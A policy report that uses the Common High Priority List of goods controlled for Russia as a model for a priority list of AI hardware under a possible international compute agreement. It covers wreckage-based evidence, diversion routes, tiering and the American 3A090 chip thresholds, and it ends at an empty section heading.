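# A priority list of AI hardware modelled on the Common High Priority List

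## The Common High Priority List and the problem it addresses

The Common High Priority List (CHPL) contains 50 customs codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan drew it up after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, largely from parts that investigators recovered on the battlefield. Its entries run from microchips and capacitors to ball bearings and computer-controlled lathes. Exporters, banks and customs officers use it to decide which shipments to examine first, since the controls on trade with Russia cover far more goods than anyone can inspect.

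An international agreement on artificial intelligence could run into the same difficulty. If states agreed to limit or monitor the computing power used for AI, they would have to track a few kinds of hardware through an enormous and mostly harmless trade in electronics. A *priority AI hardware list* would be a shared, ranked list of that hardware, modelled on the CHPL. The idea is so far hypothetical, and judging it takes some knowledge of what the CHPL does and why four governments wanted it.

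### The breadth of the controls

Export controls are laws that require the government's permission before certain goods can leave a country or reach certain buyers. After February 2022, the United States and its partners repeatedly widened their controls against Russia. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) counts 21 packages of EU sanctions up to August 2026 and describes them as the most far-reaching the EU has ever adopted.

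In the United States the work fell to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. According to JD Supra's *Current State of BIS Export Controls* (2023), a rule in force from 19 May 2023 extended the licence requirement to every six-digit code in three chapters of the customs tariff, covering machinery, electrical equipment and precision instruments, by adding the remaining 1,224 codes.

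This breadth stops exporters from avoiding the controls by declaring goods under a neighbouring code. But it doesn't help customs officers decide which shipments to inspect. Milking machines are in one of those three chapters, so on paper they need a licence for Russia just as microprocessors do.

The parts that mattered most were also hard to pick out because they were ordinary. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) singles out integrated circuits and radio transceiver modules, which turned up in Russian missiles and drones but also have wide commercial uses, so a crate of them does not look military. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, found that Russia took a nearly negligible share of the sanctioning countries' exports of these goods, both before and after the controls. Opening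 crates at random would therefore turn up almost no goods bound for Russia. They also consider it unrealistic to separate legitimate trade from goods that travel on to Russia through Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye, because exports to those places are so large.

### The list and its growth

On 19 May 2023, the day the 1,224 codes came under control, BIS also issued guidance on just nine. These were the codes it most wanted exporters to watch, four for integrated circuits and five for other electronics, and they survive as the top two of the list's four tiers. (The tiers rank goods by how badly Russia needs them and how hard it would find them to replace.)

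The longer list followed within weeks. BIS's *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia's Illegal Invasion* (2023) reports that the United States published 38 codes in July 2023. It also announces seven more in September, including codes for heavy-vehicle bearings and navigation antennae, for a total of 45. In February 2024 the partners added five codes for computer-controlled machine tools and their parts, bringing the total to 50.

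The UK government's *Russia Sanctions* (2023) page first included a list on 30 May 2023, and its change log records the same additions of seven and then five codes. Subtracting those 12 from 50 leaves 38, so if the log is complete, Britain published the longer, 38-code list more than a month before the United States did.

Both BIS and the British government present the list as something they will revise as they learn more, but they have not added a code since February 2024. The European Commission's *List of common high priority items* (2024) still shows 22 February 2024 as its last update, and Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) still counted 50 types of goods in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the July issue of the KSE study. The British government has updated its page twice since adding the last five codes, both times to add translations. It added Russian and Turkish first, then Armenian, Georgian,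 Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin in August 2024, which suggests whose traders it hoped to reach.

The shared list has not changed for almost three years, while each partner has kept adjusting its own rules. In March 2026 Britain revised its separate list of British goods at higher risk of reaching Russia, according to the log of the UK government's *Countering Russian sanctions evasion and circumvention* (2025). In April the Council of the EU (2026) added 60 organisations to one of its sanctions lists. The 50 codes on the shared list may already cover what matters, or the four governments may find it too much trouble to agree on more. It is hard to tell from outside, but the second possibility would be a problem for a list of AI hardware, where products change every year or two.

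In the United States, the CHPL does not itself ban anything. Thompson Hine, a law firm, explained in September 2023 that every item then on the list already needed a licence for Russia and Belarus. The export regulations list the nine top codes in one supplement and the rest in another, so the licence requirement would remain if BIS removed a code from the CHPL. By listing a good, BIS warns that someone is likely to try to send it to Russia illegally and strongly encourages checks on who is buying. The British version works in much the same way. The UK government notes that all the listed items are under sanctions and that the list does not show the full extent of those sanctions. The European Commission correctly calls the goods "prohibited", but the list only repeats a prohibition set by the EU's sanctions law.

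The four partners that drew up the list do not include South Korea or Taiwan. Risinger and Hilgenstock call both global leaders in microelectronics and count them among twelve jurisdictions that control exports to Russia. Their absence from the group may matter little for Russian weapons, since both apply controls anyway, but it would matter a great deal for AI, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's leading AI chips and South Korean firms make most of the memory used with them.

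### The vocabulary of export control

An *export licence* is a government's permission for a particular export. An American firm that wants to sell ball bearings to a Russian factory, for example, must first ask BIS for one, and should expect a refusal.

Two numbering systems classify the goods. The Harmonized System, used by customs authorities worldwide, assigns *HS codes* mainly by what goods are and what they are made of. The first six digits mean the same in every country that uses the system, so tantalum capacitors are 8532.21 in both the Netherlands and Japan. The *control number* (in full, Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN) is American and depends on technical properties. Advanced AI chips, for instance, fall under 3A090. Goods that are subject to the American regulations but have no control number of their own, including many everyday electronic parts, are labelled EAR99.

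HS codes and export control numbers do not match one to one. BIS names 27 control numbers, besides EAR99, for goods that fall within the 50 HS codes of the CHPL. A washing machine's controller chip and a powerful AI processor can both be classified under 8542.31, the code for processors and controllers, and only the control number distinguishes them. The four partners nonetheless based their list on HS codes, which customs officers anywhere can read on a declaration.

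The other terms describe what happens to goods after the first sale. *Re-export* is shipment from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Malaysia buys an American-made chip and sells it on to Kazakhstan. The United States claims authority over many such resales, so the distributor may need an American licence even though the goods don't pass through the United States again. *Diversion* is delivery to a user or country other than the permitted one, as when an oscilloscope ordered by a university laboratory in Serbia ends up in a Russian missile plant.

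A *transshipment hub* is a third country or territory through which goods pass on their way to a buyer who could not have bought them directly. Hong Kong is the standard example. Risinger and colleagues report that after the controls it became Russia's largest source of the integrated circuits in the top tier, and they think some of these were probably Western products that a reseller had marked up. Most hubs also do ordinary trade. The UK government's *Countering Russian sanctions evasion* (February 2025 version) suggests extra checks on customers in fourteen places, including Armenia and Vietnam, but says Britain fully supports trade with them where the goods stay out of Russia.

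### The hardware in an AI data centre

A list for AI would start from three classes of equipment: accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and networking equipment.

An *accelerator* is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Training or running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which requires many small multiplications that can be done at the same time. An accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once, while a conventional processor has far fewer but more versatile cores that work through long chains of varied instructions. The best-known kind of accelerator is the data-centre GPU, a descendant of the graphics chips in gaming computers. Firms usually install several in one server, often eight, and a large data centre holds tens of thousands or more.

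Those arithmetic units sit idle whenever data arrives late, and *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is designed to prevent that. Manufacturers stack memory chips, run thousands of vertical connections through the stack, and mount it beside the accelerator in the same package. The short distance and many connections let data move very fast. The main version of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, reads from its memory at more than three terabytes a second, roughly thirty times as fast as an ordinary desktop computer reads from its own. HBM crosses borders as separate stacks on their way to a packaging plant and, later, inside finished accelerators, where no one can see it without opening the product.

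*Networking equipment* connects the accelerators so that they work as one machine. A large model does not fit on a single chip, and training it on one would take far too long, so engineers divide the work among thousands of accelerators. After each small step of training, the chips must exchange results before they can begin the next, so a slow connection leaves them all idle. Very fast short links carry this traffic within a server or a rack. Network cards, switches and optical cables carry it across the building, and many of these are similar to the equipment in any large data centre. Trade in networking equipment is therefore probably the hardest of the three classes to tell apart from harmless trade.

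The CHPL already covers AI hardware incidentally. Its first tier includes processors and memories, and its second includes switching equipment, under codes too broad to separate AI hardware from other products. BIS lists 3A090, the control number for advanced AI chips, among the control numbers that occur within the 50 codes. But the partners chose the codes with missiles in mind, and a list that flags every processor would not help someone looking for accelerators.

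### What an AI agreement would be

In this report, an *AI agreement* is an international agreement that limits or monitors the computing power used for AI, and therefore depends on information about where the hardware goes. It might cap the computing power a developer may use to train one model, or require governments to declare every data centre above a certain size.

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement of this kind appears to exist, though China and the United States have come closer to discussing one than before. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that a September summit in Washington produced a plan for a channel on AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always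 be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how that would work. These understandings cover conduct and communication, and none of the reported terms limits chips.

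Other initiatives deal with institutions or supply chains. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that an agreement on a new international body was signed in July. The body might eventually become a place to negotiate limits. In November the United States and partners signed the Pax Silica declaration on the security of AI supply chains. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

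The existing hard limits on AI hardware are ones that individual governments impose on other countries. For example, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the American rules on advanced chips to restrict China's access to technology for its military. China did not consent to those rules, just as Russia did not consent to the controls behind the CHPL. An AI agreement could instead include the countries whose hardware is monitored. As parties, they might open their records to one another, and they would have a say in what goes on the list.

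Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verifying agreed limits would still depend partly on someone noticing when a few thousand accelerators are diverted. Would a short, ranked list of hardware, shared among governments as the four partners share the CHPL, make such diversions easier to notice? What would its makers have to do differently from those of the CHPL?

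## Finding out which parts matter

When a Russian drone or missile comes down in Ukraine, some of the electronics inside often survive, and their markings show what Russia has managed to buy. The four partners drew much of the CHPL from such evidence. Turning debris into a usable record takes several steps, and errors can occur at most of them.

### From wreckage to database

Soldiers collect the wreckage and laboratories examine it. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) thanks the troops who seized the weapons and credits the Kyiv Scientific Research Institute of Forensic Expertise, among other research centres, with identifying the components. Criminal investigators also handle some of the wreckage. After one drone attack on Kyiv, the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) used markings on launch-catapult mounts to trace them to a manufacturer in Suzhou, China, and opened a war-crimes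 case over the attack.

A chip has room for only a few characters, usually a product number and some factory codes. One chip from a Russian Geran-4 drone is marked 47CED9U LM5117 PMH, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone*. The Geran-4 is a jet-powered attack drone that Russia first used in May 2026. LM5117 is a Texas Instruments product number, and anyone can look it up to learn that the chip steps a voltage down. Some parts also have a four-digit date code, with two digits for the year and two for the week, so 2607 means the seventh week of 2026.

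Some markings are false, so the company whose logo appears on a chip may not have made it. Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026) reports that Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, judged more than half of the components it identified in North Korean missiles to be counterfeit, and that it found counterfeits in Russian and Iranian weapons too. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the company to trace its customers, but a smaller one for the CHPL, because a counterfeit voltage converter falls under the same customs code as a real one and still shows that Russia needed a voltage converter.

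Once analysts have attributed a part to a manufacturer, they enter it in a public database. The NACP's database opened in December 2023 with 2,453 components, The Kyiv Independent reported, and the NACP invited journalists and foreign officials to subscribe to alerts about new entries. Ukraine's military intelligence now publishes a larger database. On 13 November 2026 it held 6,377 components from 214 weapons, according to War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*. LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026) gave the August figures as 5,816 components from 202 weapons.

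Ukraine also takes the evidence directly to its partners. In May 2026, officials showed European ambassadors parts from an attack days earlier, according to the President of Ukraine's *European Ambassadors Shown Foreign Components from Russian Missiles and Drones* (2026). More recently, they have begun handing over serial numbers. A manufacturer that knows only the type of chip can do very little, since it may have sold millions through distributors. A serial number may let it find the batch and the first buyer.

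By July Ukraine had given partner governments hundreds of these numbers, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the president's commissioner for sanctions, said one Dutch company's parts had disappeared from Shahed drones, the family that includes the Geran, because of joint work with manufacturers and law enforcement. That is encouraging, but Russia may have found another supplier of parts that do the same job.

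The database counts what UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, calls distinct components, and its "weapons" are models, so a thousand identical chips from a thousand identical drones should not add a thousand entries. *Ουκρανία* (Τραφαλής, 2026), in the Greek edition of HuffPost, gives a far higher figure of more than 16,000, from a separate count credited to Ukraine's Prosecutor General. If prosecutors log every piece as an item of evidence, both figures could be right.

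Other official totals are harder to reconcile. After one night's attack in October 2025, President Zelensky said that 549 missiles and drones contained over 100,000 foreign parts, or about 180 per weapon, according to the President of Ukraine's *Over 100,000 Foreign-Made Components Found in the Drones and Missiles* (2025). In July 2026 Vlasiuk gave a total of 35,000 parts for the roughly 6,360 weapons that Russia had fired at Kyiv and its region in six months, or five or six per weapon. Yet in September he said a single drone contained just under 100, as reported in NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026), so the 35,000 cannot be a full count of individual parts. The database is the safer source because readers can at least look up its entries.

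### The Geran-4 of 12 August 2026

On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4 over Kyiv Oblast. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes the intelligence report on the wreckage. The drone contained nearly 100 foreign parts, and the analysts attributed most of them to American companies. Of the twelve parts that carried a date of manufacture, seven were made in 2026, three in 2025 and two in 2024.

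The newest parts include timing chips with the marks of the American firm CTS, made in January, February and March 2026. A small diode attributed to Vishay, another American firm, dates from mid-February, and a microcontroller attributed to the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics from early February.

These dates are strong evidence of recent supply. None of the twelve parts came from stocks Russia built up before the invasion. The March chips left their factory, reached a drone plant in Russia and flew to Kyiv in less than five and a half months. The dates would still be evidence of recent supply even if some of the parts were counterfeit, because a forger working before the war had no reason to print 2026 on a chip. Vlasiuk had already said on 3 July that parts from 2026 might turn up within weeks.

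The dates show nothing about the other parts, of which there are well over 80, and some of those could be old stock. Manufacturers choose whether and how to print a date, so the dated parts are not a random sample, and they don't show that seven-twelfths of the drone's electronics were new. The seven newest parts also include at least three timing chips with the same maker's marks, which may have come through a single supplier.

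The parts' route to Russia is also unknown. The microcontroller's last known stop is Malaysia, where it was assembled and tested, according to its inscriptions, and where STMicroelectronics has a large plant. When Yurchenko and partner outlets asked the manufacturers how the parts had reached Russia, STMicroelectronics and Vishay described their compliance policies but did not answer the question, and CTS did not reply.

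Reconstructing a route requires other sources. For an older model, the Geran-2, The Kyiv Independent and its partners combined Ukrainian intelligence files on the wreckage with Russian customs records. *A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how another group of reporters identified the Chinese manufacturer of a modem found in a Geran-5, then posed as a Russian military supplier and received an invoice for $2.87 million. They needed the invoice to show that the company was willing to supply Russia's drone plant.

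Even a proven route may not stay useful for long. Livingstone (2026) notes in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* that Russia can replace its intermediaries almost as quickly as governments sanction them.

### Gaps in the evidence

Wreckage is a biased sample of what Russia buys. Analysts see only weapons that fell where Ukrainians could reach them and survived in recognisable pieces. A drone that an interceptor knocks down probably yields more evidence than a ballistic missile that explodes on its target. Factory machinery does not appear in battlefield wreckage, so the CHPL's five codes for machine tools and their parts must rest largely on other evidence, such as trade data or intelligence about Russian plants.

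The parts analysts find also depend on which copy of a weapon they recover. IO+, a Dutch technology site, reports 294 foreign components in Geran-2 drones from the Alabuga plant, against 112 in earlier ones from the Kupol plant. An analyst who had recovered only Kupol drones could have missed more than half of the foreign components Alabuga needed.

The bigger problem in ranking goods is that a part's presence does not show how hard it would be to replace. American companies supplied more than three-quarters of the components in the Geran-4 drone's onboard computer, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026), but that share gives a capacitor the same weight as a processor. UNITED24 Media's *Unboxing Russia’s Geran-4 Drone* lists both Taiwanese relays and a Chinese turbojet engine among the drone's key foreign parts, though Russia could surely replace the relays sooner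 than the engine.

Someone therefore has to work out what each part does. In October 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence listed 37 foreign electronic parts in the Kometa, a module that protects the satellite navigation of Russian drones, missiles and guided bombs from jamming. Of these, 28 came from the United States, three each from Japan and China, two from Switzerland and one from Taiwan. Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026) explains that the module's signal processing depends on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after purchase, which a list of parts alone would not show. The intelligence release also identified 13 pieces of foreign production equipment, which analysts almost certainly could not have found in a crashed drone.

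If repeated teardowns show that Russia keeps using an American chip in one weapon model after another, even though sanctions make it more expensive and slower to obtain, then a good substitute is probably hard to find. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument. It relies on experts who dismantle the weapons, who had seen no clear sign that Russian or Chinese parts were replacing advanced components from countries with export controls (Chinese parts have become more common since). However, continued use may show only that the smuggling works, because a buyer who can still get the original has little reason to look for a substitute.

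So people can draw up different lists from the same wreckage. Bilousova and colleagues left out some goods on the partners' list, including smartphones, because their use is largely civilian, and added others that they considered critical. Their list had 485 ten-digit customs codes when the partners' had 45 six-digit ones, though the two numbers are not directly comparable because ten-digit codes are much narrower.

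In November 2026 the FSB, Russia's security service, added information about foreign-made materials and components used by arms manufacturers to a list of information whose disclosure to foreigners could threaten Russia's security, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026). People who pass such information abroad risk prosecution or designation as a "foreign agent". The order cannot hide the markings on a drone that has already crashed in Ukraine, but it could frighten the people inside Russia who know how the parts got there, which the wreckage doesn't show.

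### Evidence of diversion for AI hardware

Engineers already know that large-scale training takes accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and fast networking, and manufacturers publish most of the relevant specifications, so the makers of a priority AI hardware list would not need teardowns to learn which products matter. But they would lack evidence about which products smugglers move, whether as whole servers or loose components, and through whom.

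Investigators who find a chip in a crashed drone learn that the weapon uses it and that Russia obtained it. But a diverted accelerator sits in a data centre, perhaps for years, where outsiders don't see it. Wreckage occasionally contains AI hardware, and UNITED24 Media mentions Shahed drones with Nvidia equipment, but equipment small enough to fly in a drone isn't evidence of who is training large models.

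Five other kinds of evidence could fill part of the gap. The table compares what each can establish about a given product.

| Evidence | Exact product | Route and buyer | Scale of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court records | Usually, down to the model | Yes, for the people in the case | Only the shipments in the case |
| Seizures | Yes, from the goods themselves | The declared route, seldom the real buyer | Only what officers caught |
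| End-use checks | Yes, by serial number | That goods are missing, seldom where they went | Only the sites visited |
| Trade anomalies | No, only a customs code | Countries, but no firms | A rough estimate |
| Declared inventories | Yes, if they include models and serial numbers | Where the hardware should be | All declared hardware, if the declarations are honest |

Court records give the fullest account of a single smuggling scheme. To win a conviction, prosecutors may have to produce the invoices, the messages between the middlemen and the false labels on the crates, all of which can inform the list. An indictment is weaker evidence because it contains only allegations. The main drawback of court records is that investigations and trials can take years, so a list that waited for convictions would mostly name hardware from earlier generations. Courts also hear cases only where governments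 choose to prosecute, so a transshipment hub may have no convictions either because there is no smuggling there or because its government isn't looking for it.

Seizures are quicker, and officers can read the model and serial number off the product. An accelerator is much easier to trace than a voltage converter because it costs thousands of times as much and the manufacturer sells it to far fewer customers.

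But what customs officers seize depends on what they look for. Drone wreckage is mostly free of this bias, because air defences shoot down drones whatever chips they contain. Officers with a list of accelerators will open crates that might hold accelerators, so they'll find more accelerators than switches even if smugglers move both equally often. Their seizures would then seem to show that the list was right. To correct for this, customs services would have to inspect some shipments at random and count all their inspections, including those that found nothing.

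In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where the export licence requires them to be. If 400 accelerators are missing from a warehouse in Malaysia, that is good evidence that the model is a target for diversion. A successful check shows only that the hardware was there that day. The owner could move it the next week, or rent it over the internet to a customer who could not legally have bought it. Officials also cannot inspect sites that refuse them entry.

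Trade anomalies are the broadest but least precise source of evidence. An analyst might notice that exports of servers to a small country have tripled although nobody has announced a new data centre there. *Mirror statistics*, which estimate a country's imports from the exports that its trading partners report, can reveal such a jump even when the importing country publishes no data. But the jump could have an innocent cause, such as a new regional distributor, and the customs codes are too broad to show which product is being shipped. An anomaly alone is therefore a poor reason to add a product to a list, though it is a good reason to send inspectors.

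The parties to an AI agreement could promise to declare their inventories of hardware. The CHPL has no counterpart to this, because Russia was never going to tell the four partners what it had bought. Suppose manufacturers report that they delivered 100,000 accelerators of one model to the member states, and the members declare 92,000 in use and 3,000 in storage or scrapped. The missing 5,000 are a reason to watch that model closely, even before anyone knows who has them. The method depends on honest records from the manufacturers, and on serial numbers, so that two owners cannot declare the same accelerator. It fails for hardware from any manufacturer that doesn't report.

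Inventories and failed end-use checks would therefore be the best grounds for moving a product up the list, and court records and seizures would show how the diversion works. A new accelerator's specifications are enough to justify adding it on the day it goes on sale, without waiting for any of this evidence. The list's makers can then revise its rank as evidence comes in.

This arrangement would be more vulnerable to secrecy than Ukraine's is. If a member state copied the FSB's order and classified its data on AI hardware, the other parties would have no wreckage to examine instead. An agreement would need to make the declarations compulsory and treat a refusal to declare as a violation.

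## Choosing and ranking the items

The four partners sorted their 50 codes into tiers to set which of the parts found in Russian weapons should be watched most closely. BIS gives three reasons for putting a good in the top tier: advanced Russian precision-guided weapons depend on it, Russia does not make it, and few manufacturers worldwide do.

A priority AI hardware list could use these reasons, but the one about Russian production needs rethinking because an AI agreement may have no single target country, and the country that worries the others most may be a member.

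### The four tiers of the CHPL

Tier 1 has four codes, which cover processors, memories, amplifiers and all other integrated circuits. Tier 2 has five codes, including codes for tantalum capacitors, radio-navigation equipment and network switches. BIS thinks Russia may be able to make some of these Tier 2 goods, but that it prefers to buy them from the United States and its partners. Tier 3.A adds 16 codes for electronics such as diodes, transistors, plugs and digital cameras, which have a wider range of suppliers.

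Up to this point, the goods get easier to replace on the way down the list. The partners grouped the remaining 25 codes by type. Tier 3.B has nine codes for mechanical and optical parts, among them ball bearings, telescopic sights and aircraft parts. Tier 4.A has eleven, mostly for equipment that makes or tests electronics, such as oscilloscopes and the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips. Tier 4.B has five for computer-controlled machine tools and their parts. According to WTTL's *BIS*, a trade newsletter's account of the September 2023 update, the tiers are in order of criticality, and tier 3 was split into mechanical and non-mechanical goods for clarity.

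That order is hard to justify in the lower tiers. Russia can buy low-voltage plugs (tier 3.A) almost anywhere. Far fewer manufacturers make machining centres precise enough for missile parts (tier 4.B), and each machine can produce parts for many years, so by BIS's own reasoning they should rank above plugs. The partners probably put them last because they started with parts found in wreckage and added machine tools only in February 2024. The European Commission describes the list as covering goods found in Russian weapons or critical to producing them, and those two groups are hard to rank on one scale.

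BIS applies its most comprehensive controls to tiers 1 and 2, the highest in the ranking, including controls on some goods made outside the United States.

Ranking also helps when there are few inspectors. Suppose a customs office can open 50 of the 1,000 listed shipments that pass through it each month, and that 20 of them are secretly bound for Russia. Choosing at random, officers will find an average of one of these 20 a month. If 12 of the 20 are among the 100 shipments in tier 1, spending all 50 inspections on that tier will find an average of six. This gain depends on an accurate ranking. Smugglers can read the list too, so the office should keep a few inspections for the lower tiers.

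Small or overstretched customs services most need a shared ranking. The European Court of Auditors found that differences in administrative capacity affect how EU members carry out the sanctions. It calls "forum-shopping" a key risk, meaning that traders look for the member state with the laxest enforcement. A shared ranking won't give a weak customs service more staff, but its officers will at least start by checking the same goods as officers elsewhere.

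### Who makes AI hardware

All three classes of AI hardware are critical to large-scale training, so the first of BIS's reasons is little help in distinguishing them. The number of suppliers is more useful. For an AI agreement, the equivalent of the question about Russian production is whether a buyer could get the good from a manufacturer that does not report to the agreement. That depends heavily on whether China joins.

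Accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The four American companies all rely on TSMC, in Taiwan, to make their leading chips. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their accelerators for their own data centres, which makes the chips hard to divert. This is changing. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its chips, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026). For now, resellers mainly handle Nvidia's accelerators, with AMD's some way behind.

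Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend accelerators to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. So a Chinese developer can buy accelerators that no American rule covers, but a smuggler in a third country would struggle to find a large supply of them. A list for customs officers would miss most of Huawei's output, because chips made and installed in China never pass through customs. If China joined an AI agreement, declared inventories would have to include those chips.

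High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has even fewer suppliers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. BIS (2024) first imposed export controls on HBM in December 2024. Chinese companies, including the memory maker CXMT, have been developing their own, and Huawei announced in 2025 that its next accelerators would use its own HBM. It is still hard to judge from outside how much they can make and how good it is. If Chinese chipmakers are still short of HBM, a crate of HBM stacks may be worth more to them than a crate of finished accelerators, because they could use the stacks to complete chips they already know how to make.

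Only the fastest networking equipment is scarce. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, the first network switch chip to move 102.4 terabits a second, entered volume production in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play* (2026). Nvidia's competing product was not due in volume until the second half of the year. But a builder who can't get the fastest chip can use several slower ones, though this adds some delay and takes more power and cabling. Huawei makes its own switches, and Chinese companies are among the world's largest suppliers of the optical modules that connect them. Most networking equipment would not make the top tier under BIS's test of whether an item has a limited number of manufacturers.

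BIS's three reasons don't cover how much legitimate trade there is in the same items, which matters a great deal to an inspector. Many chips in the CHPL's top tier have enormous civilian markets, and the partners could hardly avoid listing them because Russian missiles contain ordinary chips. A list of AI hardware could more easily focus on items with little legitimate trade. Few people need a data-centre accelerator for anything other than AI or scientific computing, and almost nobody outside the chip industry needs a loose stack of HBM.

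### The American thresholds

The United States already has a numerical definition of an advanced AI chip, in control number 3A090. It rests mainly on two quantities.

*Total processing performance* (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The basic operation in AI is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which manufacturers count as two operations. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies:

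TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The bit length is there because a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Without it, a manufacturer could make a chip seem twice as fast by quoting its speed for shorter numbers.

*Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area.

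| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Paragraph a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Paragraph b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Paragraph b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip needs to satisfy only one row. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. This exemption covers most gaming hardware.

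Paragraph c covers HBM and uses *memory bandwidth density*, the gigabytes per second that a stack or package delivers divided by its area in square millimetres. The control applies above 2. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes a second from 110 square millimetres, roughly what HBM3 offers, has a density of about 7.3, while the memory chips in a desktop computer are far below 1. This gap makes the HBM threshold much harder to get around than the ones for processors.

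These numbers come from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* as of 12 August 2026. The eCFR is a continuously updated online version of the American regulations, but not their official legal edition. The processor thresholds match those in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (February 2025). A newer chip rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It changes which transactions need a licence, but its summary mentions no change to the thresholds.

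### Working out the numbers for an H100

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example because the company has published the figures for it. For the main version, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Find the right speed. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches that only by skipping zeros in specially prepared tables of numbers. The American rule uses the speed for ordinary, dense tables, which is half as high: 1,979 trillion.
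2. Multiply by the bit length: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
3. Check the other bit lengths and keep the highest result. At 16 bits the H100 manages about 989.5 trillion operations, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832. The TPP is therefore 15,832.
4. Divide by the area of the chip, 814 square millimetres: 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4.

The H100's TPP and density are each about 3.3 times their thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. Its predecessor, the A100 from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold.

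The calculation relies on the manufacturer's own claims, because the rule requires exporters to use the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises. This works as long as companies want to advertise high speeds, but a company that wanted to keep a chip off the list would have a reason to understate its speed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) addressed this problem for certain sales to China by requiring an independent American laboratory to test samples before export. Parties to an AI agreement would probably want similar tests, by laboratories they all accept, before they trusted the specifications of a rival's chips.

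### The interconnect threshold of 2022

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, also tested how fast a chip could exchange data. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, it applied to chips that could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second across all their inputs and outputs combined. A chip was covered only if it also met a threshold for processing power. Testing data exchange was sensible because accelerators that train a model together have to swap results constantly.

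Nvidia responded within weeks by offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later cut the H100's rate from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and sold the result as the H800. Both modified chips were legal and still very good for AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with a good deal of engineering to keep the slower links from slowing the training.

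In October 2023 BIS replaced the old paragraph with the simpler paragraphs a and b, which dropped interconnect speed and added performance density. The A800 and H800 then needed a licence because of their processing performance alone. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2 in paragraph b. It also read from its memory faster than an H100. The US government still imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025.

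Chip designers will give up whatever specification a rule measures, as long as customers can do without it. Interconnect speed turned out to be easy to give up, partly because software can make up for some of the loss. BIS still collects the figure from exporters who want to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but that speed no longer determines whether 3A090 covers a chip. Defining the networking items on an AI list by their purpose, such as linking accelerators within a rack, would be safer than relying on a speed threshold.

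### Complete servers and chipmaking tools

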